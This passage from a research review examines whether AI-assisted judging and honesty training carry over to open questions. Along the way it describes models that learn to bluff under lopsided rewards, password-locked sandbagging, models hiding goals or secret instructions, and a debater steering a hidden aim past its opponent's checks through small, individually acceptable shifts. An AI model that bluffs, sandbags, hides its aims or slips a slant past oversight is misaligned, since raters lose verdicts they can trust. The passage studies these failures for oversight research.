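Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7 percentage points on the two unfamiliar sets. The help carried over almost completely to SVAMP, which resembles the grade-school training problems, but nearly vanished on TheoremQA, which is much harder. Distance from the training problems can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also helped little on AQuA, which was part of its training. The critic may not be the only cause of the weak result on TheoremQA, because a solver that gets only a fifth of the problems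 right may be unable to fix a mistake even after the critic has found it.

The critic's verdicts help to separate these explanations. Xi and colleagues also paired a Qwen2.5-7B critic with a stronger solver, a version of DeepSeek-R1. On MATH problems, where this solver was right 84.6% of the time, the critic judged 93.0% of solutions correctly. On TheoremQA, where the solver was right only 21.6% of the time, the critic judged 51.1% correctly. The researchers present this result, double what other critics managed, as a sign of strong generalisation, but a critic that called every solution wrong would have scored 78.4%. The trained critic must have approved at least a third of the wrong solutions. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as solver, the critic judged 46.6% of the TheoremQA solutions correctly, while rejecting everything would have scored nearly 79%.

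The critic that had only imitated examples scored 24.4% with the DeepSeek solver, about what it would get by approving everything. Both critics seem to have carried over an expectation from training, where about half or more of the solutions they saw were right. Reinforcement learning weakened that expectation but didn't remove it. The same kind of expectation can make help fail on open questions. If most proposed answers to a hard research question are wrong, an assistant trained on questions where most are right will approve too many of them, even if it is sincere and doesn't know that the question is open.

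Better detection of wrong answers also added little to the solver's accuracy. With the DeepSeek solver, the imitation-trained critic raised accuracy on TheoremQA by 8.1 points. The trained critic's verdicts were right twice as often, but it raised accuracy by only 8.8 points. Most of that gain must have come from something other than recognising wrong answers, perhaps just from giving the solver another attempt.

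Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and it rated 93.3% of them as high quality. This shows that successful critiques mostly succeeded for good reasons. But the review left out failed critiques, and how the critic argues when it fails matters more on hard problems.

Skill at solving problems, rather than helping someone judge them, follows a similar pattern as difficulty rises. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 MATH problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on held-out MATH problems and from 7.7% to 14.3% on the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Success on the harder exam nearly doubled, but training removed only 7% of the errors there, compared with 29% on MATH. Training on easier problems can therefore help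 with hard ones, though the model still fails on most of them. An assistant that fails this often has to recognise how often it does so, and the critic's results on TheoremQA suggest that it won't automatically learn to.

### Transfer of a critic or reuse of a recipe

Xi and colleagues also tried their method on summaries of news articles, which have no single correct answer, and described the result as strong generalisation to open-ended tasks. The method carried over, but they trained a new critic on 5,000 articles rather than using the one they had trained on mathematics. In place of an answer key, they used scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

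The critic gave each summary a mark from 1 to 10. It received more reward the closer its mark was to the reward model's, and more again when the same reward model scored the revised summary highly. After training, its marks differed from the reward model's by about 1.0 point on average, compared with 2.8 for the untrained critic. The revised summaries scored 20.8 on the reward model's scale, compared with 19.7 for the originals and 19.9 for summaries revised with an untrained critic.

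This shows that the two-stage procedure can run without an answer key. But the critic then learns to match the reward model's scores instead of known answers. If the reward model gives a high score to a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong, the critic is rewarded for rating it highly too. The test can't reveal this problem because its scores come from the same reward model used in training. An experiment on transfer would have trained a critic on mathematics, had it criticize summaries without further training, and had people check its criticisms against the articles.

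The same distinction applies to claims about other methods. LACIE's result on TruthfulQA and Band and colleagues' result on biographies are evidence about trained assistants, because the researchers changed only the questions. If a team retrains its assistant for each new field, good results show that the method works wherever a suitable reward exists, but open questions lack such a reward.

### Checked answers and open-ended conversation

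If training on questions with known answers made models generally better at open-ended tasks, it might not matter much that those tasks have no answer key. Studies usually compare models that differ in both their training questions and the kind of reward. To measure the effect of each, Yin and colleagues varied the two separately and kept the number of questions and the learning algorithm the same. For questions with recorded answers, the reward was either a check of the final answer or a reward model's score for the whole response. Chat requests have no recorded answers, so only the reward model could score them.

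The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on held-out MATH problems and on AlpacaEval 2, a test made up of open-ended requests.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Competition mathematics | answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Competition mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, with recorded answers | answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
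| Many subjects, with recorded answers | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

All the trained models did about equally well on MATH, but they differed widely on open-ended requests. There, the model trained on mathematics problems with checked answers scored 29.9, compared with 61.2 for the model trained on chat requests scored by a reward model. Switching from the answer check to the reward model on the same mathematics problems accounted for only 4.4 points of this gap, and replacing the mathematics with chat requests accounted for the other 26.9. When the training questions came from many subjects, which leave more room for good and bad ways of answering, the same change of reward added 12.7 points.

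Training on more questions with known answers doesn't seem to close the gap either. Another team's model of the same size scored 30.3 after training on 46 times as many questions, which covered many subjects and had checked answers. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of the experiment with a model twice as large.

Still, training on checked mathematics answers raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9 without any chat requests. Some of this gain may be real transfer, but the training started from a base model, which had learned to predict text and not yet to respond to requests. Any training that teaches such a model to produce a complete response would probably help a good deal.

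These scores measure preference. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model sees two responses to the same request, one of them from the model under test, and picks the one it prefers. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length. Nobody checks whether the responses' claims are true. A response can win because it is better organised, more complete or more confident, even if it is wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

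When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the first judge, the score of the model trained on checked mathematics fell from 29.9 to 8.9, and the score of the model trained on chat requests fell from 61.2 to 21.9. The chat-trained model still ranked higher, so its advantage doesn't depend on one judge. But both scores fell by about two-thirds on the same responses, so they can't be a direct measure of how true the responses are. The comparison also favors the chat-trained model, because it was trained on one model's estimate of people's preferences and then tested on another model's preferences.

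The experiment therefore shows that training on known answers leaves out much of what people like in a response. It doesn't show that this training makes an assistant less truthful on open questions, or less useful for improving a rater's verdict. Developers will probably add training on preferences to supply what people like, and the combination could produce the split policy described earlier.

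Yin and colleagues also tried this combination. They trained a model on half mathematics problems, graded by the answer check, and half chat requests, graded by the reward model. The model scored 81.0 on MATH and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 78.6 and 54.0 when the reward model graded both halves. The tests covered only skill and preference, so they can't show whether the combination led to a split policy.

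### Trust that raters bring with them

Raters also carry over their trust in the assistant from scored questions. If its accuracy drops on an unfamiliar subject but it sounds the same, they will trust it too much.

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments with people who knew an AI system was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In the second experiment, people read long answers from the model and could check them online, and some also had the model's guidance on how to check them. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when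 the answers were wrong.

The online research result is especially discouraging for open questions. The participants were checking claims with correct answers they could in principle have found, and they still came away more convinced of the wrong claims. On an open question, a search can turn up only partial evidence and other people's opinions, so there is less to stop a rater from collecting whatever supports the answer they have already read.

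The same research team reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the exam-style questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were significantly less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations made answers worse. But much of the overall improvement may have come from a simple strategy: people answered when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

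That strategy works well as long as people know some things the assistant doesn't and the assistant is usually right about the rest. People who use it don't judge the assistant's arguments, so it doesn't protect them when the assistant is less accurate in a new field.

Experience would normally correct this, but only if people find out that the answers were wrong. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that people stop trusting a teammate who keeps overstating their confidence, and cite earlier work in which an overconfident model did lasting damage to users' trust. People eventually learn whether a forecast was right, but they may never find out on questions that stay open, so the trust they built up on scored questions can last indefinitely.

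AI raters also have biases, but not necessarily the same bias towards trust. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a scientific question and then receive criticism that doesn't reveal the answer. After the criticism, the accuracy of Qwen3-max, a large model, fell from 51.2% to 48.8% on biology questions because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An assistant that has learned to argue forcefully enough to persuade a stubborn judge could badly mislead a rater that gives way this easily.

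Xu and colleagues trained smaller models to respond better to criticism. The models received a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, a smaller reward for keeping a correct one and a penalty of 1 for abandoning a correct one. In a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. So raters can improve too, but this training also needs an answer key, and all the tests used science questions with known answers.

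Raters may be better prepared for a new subject if they have learned to rely on the assistant's stated confidence rather than its overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right as often as it claims to be. On the scored questions, it reports 90% confidence for half its answers and 60% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. In a harder field, it reports 60% for almost every answer. A rater who has learned only the 75% figure will now trust it too much, while one who has learned to rely on its stated confidence will adjust without feedback.

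This works only if the assistant's calibration carries over, and the evidence is mixed. Band and colleagues' model stayed well calibrated from trivia to biomedical questions and biographies. When Xi and colleagues' critic moved from school and competition problems to university-level ones, it kept approving solutions, most of which were wrong. One difference is that Band and colleagues trained their model to express doubt, whereas the critic was rewarded for simply judging solutions right or wrong. The critic's problems also got much harder, and open questions are likely to be harder still.

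## Does honesty persist where the reward cannot check?

The critic that Xi and colleagues trained approved many wrong solutions to university-level problems. It may have been unable to tell that they were wrong, or it may have had enough information to reject them but approved them anyway because approval had usually earned reward in training. Only the second failure would be dishonest, and honesty training can't fix the first because it can't supply mathematics that a model lacks. On an open question, the two failures look the same because both produce a confident verdict.

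To separate them, researchers need tasks where they know the truth but the reward doesn't check it.

### A reward that checks only one verdict

In *Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, a small language model reads a Python function and answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure by running the function. No amount of testing can fully confirm a "correct" answer, because the next input might fail, so a reward for "correct" will sometimes go to wrong answers. Bottman and Oblomkov took the extreme case and rewarded every "correct" answer, even when the function was faulty.

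When a program is faulty, the model receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct", which is a bluff. It receives *r* for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail, and nothing if the input doesn't work. A bluff therefore always receives *b*, while an honest attempt receives *pr* on average, where *p* is the share of the model's attempted inputs that work, measured before this training starts.

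The learning algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose *k* of the *n* answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. The expected amount by which a bluff beats the average is

b − [kb + (n − k)pr]/n = [(n − k)/n] × (b − pr).

The fraction (n − k)/n is positive in any group that contains both kinds of answer, so the sign depends only on whether *b* is larger than *pr*. Honesty should therefore survive when

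pr/b > 1.

Suppose the model finds a working input in 70% of its honest attempts, and the reward is the same for either verdict, so *r* = *b*. An honest attempt then receives 0.7*b* on average, while a bluff receives *b*. In a group of four bluffs and four honest attempts, the average is 0.85*b*, so training favours the bluffs even though most honest attempts succeed. If the trainers raise *r* to 1.5*b*, an honest attempt receives 1.05*b* on average and the group's average is 1.025*b*, so training slightly favours honesty. The average rewards for bluffs and honest attempts are equal when *r* is about 1.43*b*.

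### Opposite outcomes from nearly equal pay

Most of the training runs used logic puzzles written in a simple language called Datalog. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a goal follows from them. A model can support the answer "derivable" with a proof and the answer "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check both. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded "derivable" even without a valid proof, so that it would play the same role as "correct" in the Python task. They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles that the model called underivable.

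The simple rule predicted the results well. In one 3-billion-parameter model, honesty fell to zero when *pr*/*b* was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, but ended between 94% and 100% at ratios from 1.07 to 3. The researchers defined collapse as honesty ending at or below 20%. Across seven combinations of starting model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

When the ratio is just below 1, a model can recover because training changes *p*. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs fell to lows of between 6% and 48%, then rose back to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the model's success rate on the honest task rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. The race in the title is between this improvement and the decline in honest attempts, and here the ratio passed 1 before those attempts had died out.

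In a control condition, the reward for answering "underivable" did not depend on whether the model's evidence was valid. It was given at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so the average reward was the same at the start. All four of these runs ended at 0% or 1% honesty. Checking the evidence matters because it rewards the model for getting better at finding valid evidence. A rater who accepts a fixed share of objections without checking them would not reward the assistant for that improvement.

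The order of training also matters. On harder puzzles, a model trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 ended between 20% and 47% honest. Another copy, trained first with a reward only for valid proofs and valid lists and then at the same 0.92 ratio, ended between 78% and 82% honest. Trainers of an assistant might likewise do better to start with questions where they can check every verdict, and only later add rewards for verdicts they can't check.

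### Paying too much for finding faults

Raising the reward for honest attempts doesn't solve the problem either, as the Python results show. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 training steps.

| Payoff ratio *pr*/*b* | Faulty programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
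| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

At a ratio of 3, the model finds nearly all the faulty programs but also calls more than half of the correct ones buggy. The model chooses between the same two verdicts for both kinds of program, so an update that makes "buggy" more likely for one kind also makes it more likely for the other. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the strength of this link before training and predicted that accuracy on correct programs would start to fall at a ratio of about 2.2. A second coding model also did much worse on correct programs at a ratio of 3 than at 2.

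Training on correct programs can also make the model worse at finding faulty ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the model found no faulty programs after 30 steps, though it later partly recovered. Early in training, it was learning from the correct programs to answer "correct", and it gave the same answer for the faulty ones. Without the correct programs in training, this drop disappeared, but after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

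The researchers' measure of honesty counts only the faulty programs, so a model that called every program faulty would score 100%. An assistant that reviews research proposals could likewise approve everything or object to everything. The researchers could detect both failures in their own test because they knew which programs worked.

### Does the model still have the right answer?

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether models that call underivable puzzles derivable have lost the ability to tell the two kinds apart. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to the model before reinforcement learning began, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. The models still had the information after training, and mostly failed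 to report it.

But the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models did. Someone could use known answers to choose a new cutoff. On open questions, a shifted probe might still show which claims are more doubtful, but not which cutoff separates true claims from false ones.

Such probes also may not work on new subjects. The researchers cite earlier work in which probes fitted to one coding task could separate honest code from code that exploited its tests, while probes for deception in general did much worse. Even when a probe can separate two kinds of puzzle, the model may not use that information when it answers.

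### How close is this to an open question?

The experiment is a good model of a similar imbalance that arises when an assistant reviews a research proposal. The rater can look for a specific fault that the assistant points to, but has nothing in particular to check when the assistant says it found none.

The rater-accuracy reward does not apply to open questions, though, so the pressure to bluff there would have to come from other training, such as the approval ratings discussed earlier.

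In that case, the simple rule suggests that difficult questions are the most dangerous. Suppose a confirmed fault earns 1.5 times as much as a verdict of no fault. If the assistant can demonstrate a fault in 80% of its attempts on ordinary work, the ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the reward favours honesty. If it succeeds in only 30% of attempts on harder work, the ratio is 0.45, and the reward favours bluffing. Training on some questions also affects the verdicts on others, so bluffing learned on the harder work could spread to the ordinary work.

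The researchers tested only models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and did not test open-ended tasks. The Datalog task is artificial, and they ran each setting of the Python task only once. The figure of 1 is also specific to their modified version of GRPO. They calculate that the standard version would lower the threshold for one of their models to *r* = *b*.

### When the honest answer is "I don't know"

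The honest answer to many open questions is "I don't know". A third task in *Honesty Is a Race* shows how a reward can make this answer too common. A small model was given grade-school mathematics problems and received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than abstaining when λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*). The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering was better on average when λ was below about 2.34.

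At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of the test problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering "I don't know" to those problems was dishonest because the model could work them out.

Many rewards in mathematics and programming don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is always worthwhile. Tu, Wu and colleagues compared how often models attempted factual questions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, left 81. On the questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate and its confidence matched its accuracy better. But R1 did only modestly well on the questions V3 had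 left unanswered.

The smaller models in the comparison gained less. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered, while its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0% and overconfidence grew. The reward can't be the only cause, because a version trained only to imitate another model's reasoning already left 102 unanswered. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects are neither inevitable nor unique to this kind of training.

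Unanswerable problems are a more direct test. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Song and colleagues found reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. When Song's team added such problems to the training and rewarded refusal on them, the models became willing to decline again. But this remedy also relies on an answer key, which marks the problems as unsolvable. A model could learn from it to notice when a problem leaves out a necessary number, which is much easier than noticing that an argument about an unsettled scientific question is beyond its ability.

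### Honesty training on models that lie

Experiments at Anthropic used larger models and came closer to testing transfer. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make lying models honest without using labels or examples from the settings where they measured lying. They count a statement as a lie if the model "believes" it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. To justify calling the statements lies, they looked for evidence in each setting that the model had the right information.

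| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it has the right information |
|---|---|---|
| Role pressure | States falsehoods when it plays a role such as a campaign worker | Answers truthfully without the pressure |
| Implied harm | Picks wrong answers when the user hints at misusing them | Picks the right answers to neutral versions |
| Password | Does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems with the password |
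| Secret instruction | Obeys an encrypted instruction but denies knowing of one | Could not obey it without decoding it |
| Hidden goal | Exploits known biases in an automatic scoring system but denies it | Sometimes reveals the goal under unusual prompts |

The honesty training used other conversations, in which the model had instructions to deceive people, for example by playing down dangerous faults in a car's brakes. A user then asked whether it had deceptive goals or whether its earlier advice had been honest, and the model learned to imitate a confession. Average honesty across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with an added prompt asking for complete honesty.

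The training contained no answers to the test questions, so the models were reporting more of what they already knew. Training on unrelated code or web pages helped much less, so the improvement didn't come only from further training disrupting a fragile habit of lying. This is good evidence that honesty can carry over to situations the trainers did not prepare for.

Training and prompting together raised honesty to roughly 80% or more under role pressure, under implied harm and with the secret instruction. The model with the password recovered 58% of its unlocked performance, and the model with the hidden goal improved least. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their training conversations resembled the role-pressure setting, so success there is weaker evidence of transfer.

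It is also unclear whether the password model was lying. When the researchers had it continue a conversation as the user, the simulated user called the model's wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but also called its correct ones wrong 40% of the time. Some of the wrong solutions may therefore have come from confusion rather than deception. The model with the hidden goal may not have been lying either, because a model may pursue a goal without having much information about it to report.

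Two other results bear on the split policy, in which an assistant is honest only where someone has the answers. In the first, the researchers quoted the models' statements back to them and asked whether each one was false. When comparing a false statement with a truthful one, the models rated the false one as more suspect 82% of the time on average. Training a model to lie in one context did not reliably teach it to defend the lie in another. This is mildly reassuring, although the team made little effort to build models that would lie consistently.

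In the second, they tried to give the model a separate honest mode, switched on by a special marker in the prompt. The model still lied sometimes in that mode, and it also became more honest outside it. Dishonesty learned on open questions might spread in the same way to questions with known answers, where trainers could catch it. But the password model shows that a model can keep two behaviours separate when the training examples directly teach when to use each one.

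The study trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, which newer models have since replaced, on written examples instead of with a reward. It tested them on questions where the models had relevant information and the researchers could establish the truth. On an open question, the assistant may not have such information.

### Confessions, true and false

In another approach, a model does its task and then reports separately on what it did wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI that rewards these confessions for honesty, regardless of how well the task went, and reports that the method missed few cases of misbehaviour. The rater-accuracy reward can penalize an assistant for admitting doubt, and rewarding honesty separately removes that conflict.

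*Split Personality Training* separates the roles more completely by putting the honest persona in a small set of extra weights, which the developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Honesty training therefore can't make the model worse at its task or make its ordinary output more honest. Someone would still need to switch on the persona and read its report in an assistant built this way.

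Confessions are useful only if they are more common when something is wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits that researchers had trained only into other models. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of these confessions may be true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations, but Llama also confessed to a special concern for animal welfare.

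When faults are rare, even a moderate rate of false confessions can mean that false confessions outnumber true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a hidden fault, and the assistant confesses to 90 of them. If it also confesses on 20% of the sound answers, the rater gets 180 false confessions, twice as many as true ones. If it confesses on only 2.5% of the sound answers, there are about 23 false confessions, and four out of five confessions are true. The rater can measure this rate on questions with known answers, but nobody can measure it on open questions.

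Models may also not know enough about their own behaviour to confess accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their behaviour from abstract descriptions of situations, then compared the predictions with how they actually behaved. The correlation was only 0.04 when the models reported on themselves directly, and 0.22 when they had to choose between pairs of situations. The models also understated how often they behaved harmfully.

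Both kinds of failure seem to be involved. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general instead of the model itself, which suggests the models were holding back something they could have reported. But what they could report was mostly true of AI assistants in general, so an honest answer to "How would you behave?" would still have predicted little about the particular model. *Split Personality Training* cites other work in which models had special access to information about themselves, so the limit may depend on the question.

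Bowkis and colleagues ask whether an advanced AI system would act against its developers' intentions. Developers might hope to ask the system itself. Training it to confess could stop it from denying that it would, but would not enable it to predict accurately what it would do in a situation it has never encountered.

### What a correct verdict leaves free

An assistant can also steer a rater without saying anything false or causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The rater reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which nobody in the debate examined.

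The definition of honesty used so far requires that help omit nothing that would change the verdict. This debater meets that definition and would also earn the full rater-accuracy reward. The assistant can still choose which true evidence to present, in what order and with what framing. The reward doesn't encourage it to blame the maintenance crew, but if some other part of its training does, the reward won't remove that tendency.

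Holland and colleagues express this as a combined objective,

U = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is success at the task, Ψ is success at some hidden aim, and λ is how much the hidden aim counts. If many strategies do about equally well on Φ, a debater can choose among them by Ψ at almost no cost.

They then show how this could work using a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports a probability at each of *T* steps, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the answer to a secret yes-or-no question. If Δ is small enough, an honest opponent will almost never have grounds for a challenge, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But information about the secret answer accumulates across the reports, at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until together they reveal the answer almost completely.

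In a long exchange, a debater can convey a slant through statements that are each acceptable, much as a coin's small bias shows up only over many tosses. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair after 100 tosses, because chance alone typically moves the share of heads by about 5 percentage points. After 10,000 tosses, chance typically moves it by only half a point, so the one-point bias starts to stand out.

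Letting the opponent also challenge the average drift over a run of recent reports partly fixes this problem. Averaging over 100 steps exposes a consistent bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one a single-step check would catch. In this model, a debater that keeps shifting its reports by more than that wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. The added check means more work for the person or program judging the debate.

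The result is mathematical, with no experiments on language models. It measures how much information the record contains about the secret answer, but a real rater might not notice the slant or might discount it. The remedy also relies on a trusted source that can supply the correct probability at each step. For the bridge, the source would need to supply how much of the evidence ought to concern maintenance, and a key that records only whether the bridge is safe doesn't contain that.

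## How can transfer be tested if the target questions have no answers?

Open questions have no answer key, so a team can't directly score whether AI assistance trained on questions with known answers also works on them. The team would first need the answers that the assistance is meant to help find.

Bowkis and colleagues describe this circular problem for AI systems that do safety research. In their terms, the "true task" is the work developers want done, and the "training proxy" is related work that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and a model that learns to predict the results may come to understand what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model has learned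 to predict bad measurements. Its developers could discover this only by evaluating the new experiments it designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

In assisted judging, the true task is to improve verdicts on open questions, and the proxy is to produce correct verdicts on known-answer ones. Bowkis and colleagues list three claims that have to hold before training on a proxy is justified. For an assisted rater, they come to this:

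1. Performance on the proxy is a reliable sign of performance on the true task, so an assistant that makes raters more accurate on known-answer questions also improves their verdicts on open ones.
2. That link survives the move from training to real use, where the users and their questions are different.
3. The assistant's performance also survives the move. If it got much worse at both tasks, the link could still hold, but the help would be poor.

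They worry less about the last two claims, because developers can keep training a model on the data it receives in use. This is less reassuring for assisted judging, because users' open questions come without the answers developers need to compute the rater-accuracy reward.

Models already write well even though writing has no answer key, so some people expect the first claim to come true by itself as developers train models on more kinds of checkable task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad, so human ratings were a reliable reward for it. Ratings aren't a reliable reward on questions where human judgement is systematically wrong.

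### Two ways out of the circle

Researchers could try to develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what a model will do on open questions, and test it on questions with known answers. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, gives some grounds for optimism about such work. Carlsmith argues that a lot of safety research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. But nobody can check the theory's predictions about open questions, which are the ones that matter most. How far to trust them depends on whether the theory has correctly predicted what models do when other test questions differ from their training questions by a similar amount.

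The alternative is to get better at evaluating the true task, for example by splitting a hard question into parts that people can judge. Assisted judging is one way to do this, so using it to validate assisted judging is circular. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this circularity among the fundamental problems of scalable oversight. The survey also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving. If a rater and an assistant disagree about an open question, either could be wrong. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it unclear how often this holds in safety research.

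Researchers often resort to preference scores, which don't require an answer key but don't measure accuracy. Two such scores can also change differently after the same training. When Yin and colleagues took a model trained on chat requests and trained it further on mathematics, its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its score on Arena-Hard, which also uses open-ended requests, showed no comparable drop.

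That leaves stand-ins, meaning questions that resemble open ones in some respect but whose answers somebody has or will get.

### Questions that experts can answer

Bowman and colleagues took the idea of sandwiching from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent evidence. Clinicians would then judge the result.

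The full design has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the participants adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts check the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The participants' decision to stop matters to the test because on an open question nobody will tell them they stopped too early.

The first trial mostly left that decision out. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, and acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties. Participants were still overconfident. The researchers combined the votes of the four people on each task, weighted by confidence. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. The weighting multiplies the participants' probabilities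 as if their errors were independent, which is doubtful when all four have consulted the same assistant.

It is also difficult to recruit raters who lack the relevant skill, as sandwiching requires. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without help. One scored 84% alone on the exam questions, where the others averaged 57%, and another scored 89% on the timed reading test, where the others averaged 49%. The researchers note that removing the strongest people makes it harder to see cases where help adds nothing.

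Experts can also grade free-form work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert knows roughly what they want from a strong model but can't fully specify or verify it. An expert who took no part in producing the output then grades how closely it matches what the non-expert intended.

A failed sandwiching test is a serious warning if the assistant had the relevant knowledge. Raters who can't get reliable help on questions that experts can answer are unlikely to do better where there are no experts. A pass means people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, as long as its knowledge stays within the range of human expertise.

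Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy on such tasks from complementary labels, which record only that a particular option is wrong. If each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, a rater who answers incorrectly will choose the ruled-out option a third of the time. If raters choose it in 10% of cases, about 30% of their answers are wrong, so their accuracy is about 70%. At these rates, matching the precision of an estimate from a full answer key takes nearly four times as many questions. The method also requires the right answer to be among the options.

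### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's work on fact-checking is a sandwiching experiment with more realistic material. The AI assistant was a better fact-checker than the raters but a worse one than experts. Bridgers said the team chose factuality partly because its ground truth is "arguably more objective" than judgements of preference or quality. Jain and colleagues had people check single sentences instead of whole responses because reliable labels were easier to collect for sentences. Their test set contained 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users.

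The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%, but a majority vote of raters beat the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. The team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's search results and quoted evidence. Some of this second gain may have come from practice, because the final experiment was open to people who had taken part before.

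This shows that raters and an AI system can together beat either alone, even when the AI is better on average. But the team chose the 62% threshold using accuracy on the labelled sentences and had no separate set to check it on. On open questions, the confidence level below which people do better than the AI might well be different, and nobody could find it. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, and suggest that some areas, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a good way to get them. One way fact-checking differs from many open questions is that it is objective, which made it possible to measure accuracy.

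### Whole categories held out of training

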